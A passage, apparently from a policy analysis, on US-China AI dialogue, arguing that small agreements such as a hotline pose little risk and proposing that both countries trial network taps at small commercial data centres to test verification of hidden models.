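Small agreements might make a larger one less likely if leaders can point to a hotline as proof that they have dealt with the danger. This risk seems minor at present, because without the dialogue the two governments would probably have no AI talks at all, let alone a larger agreement. A president who hesitates over voluntary reviews at home is unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

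Progress in the talks will depend on whether officials start working on verification. The exchange of testing methods comes closest, but it covers models that companies submit for testing, and inspectors would need to find models that a government was hiding. The two countries could start by trying out network taps at a small commercial data centre in each country, as part of the short rounds of testing that Daley recommends. Neither would have to accept a limit first, and both would learn how much the equipment detects and how much confidential information it reveals.
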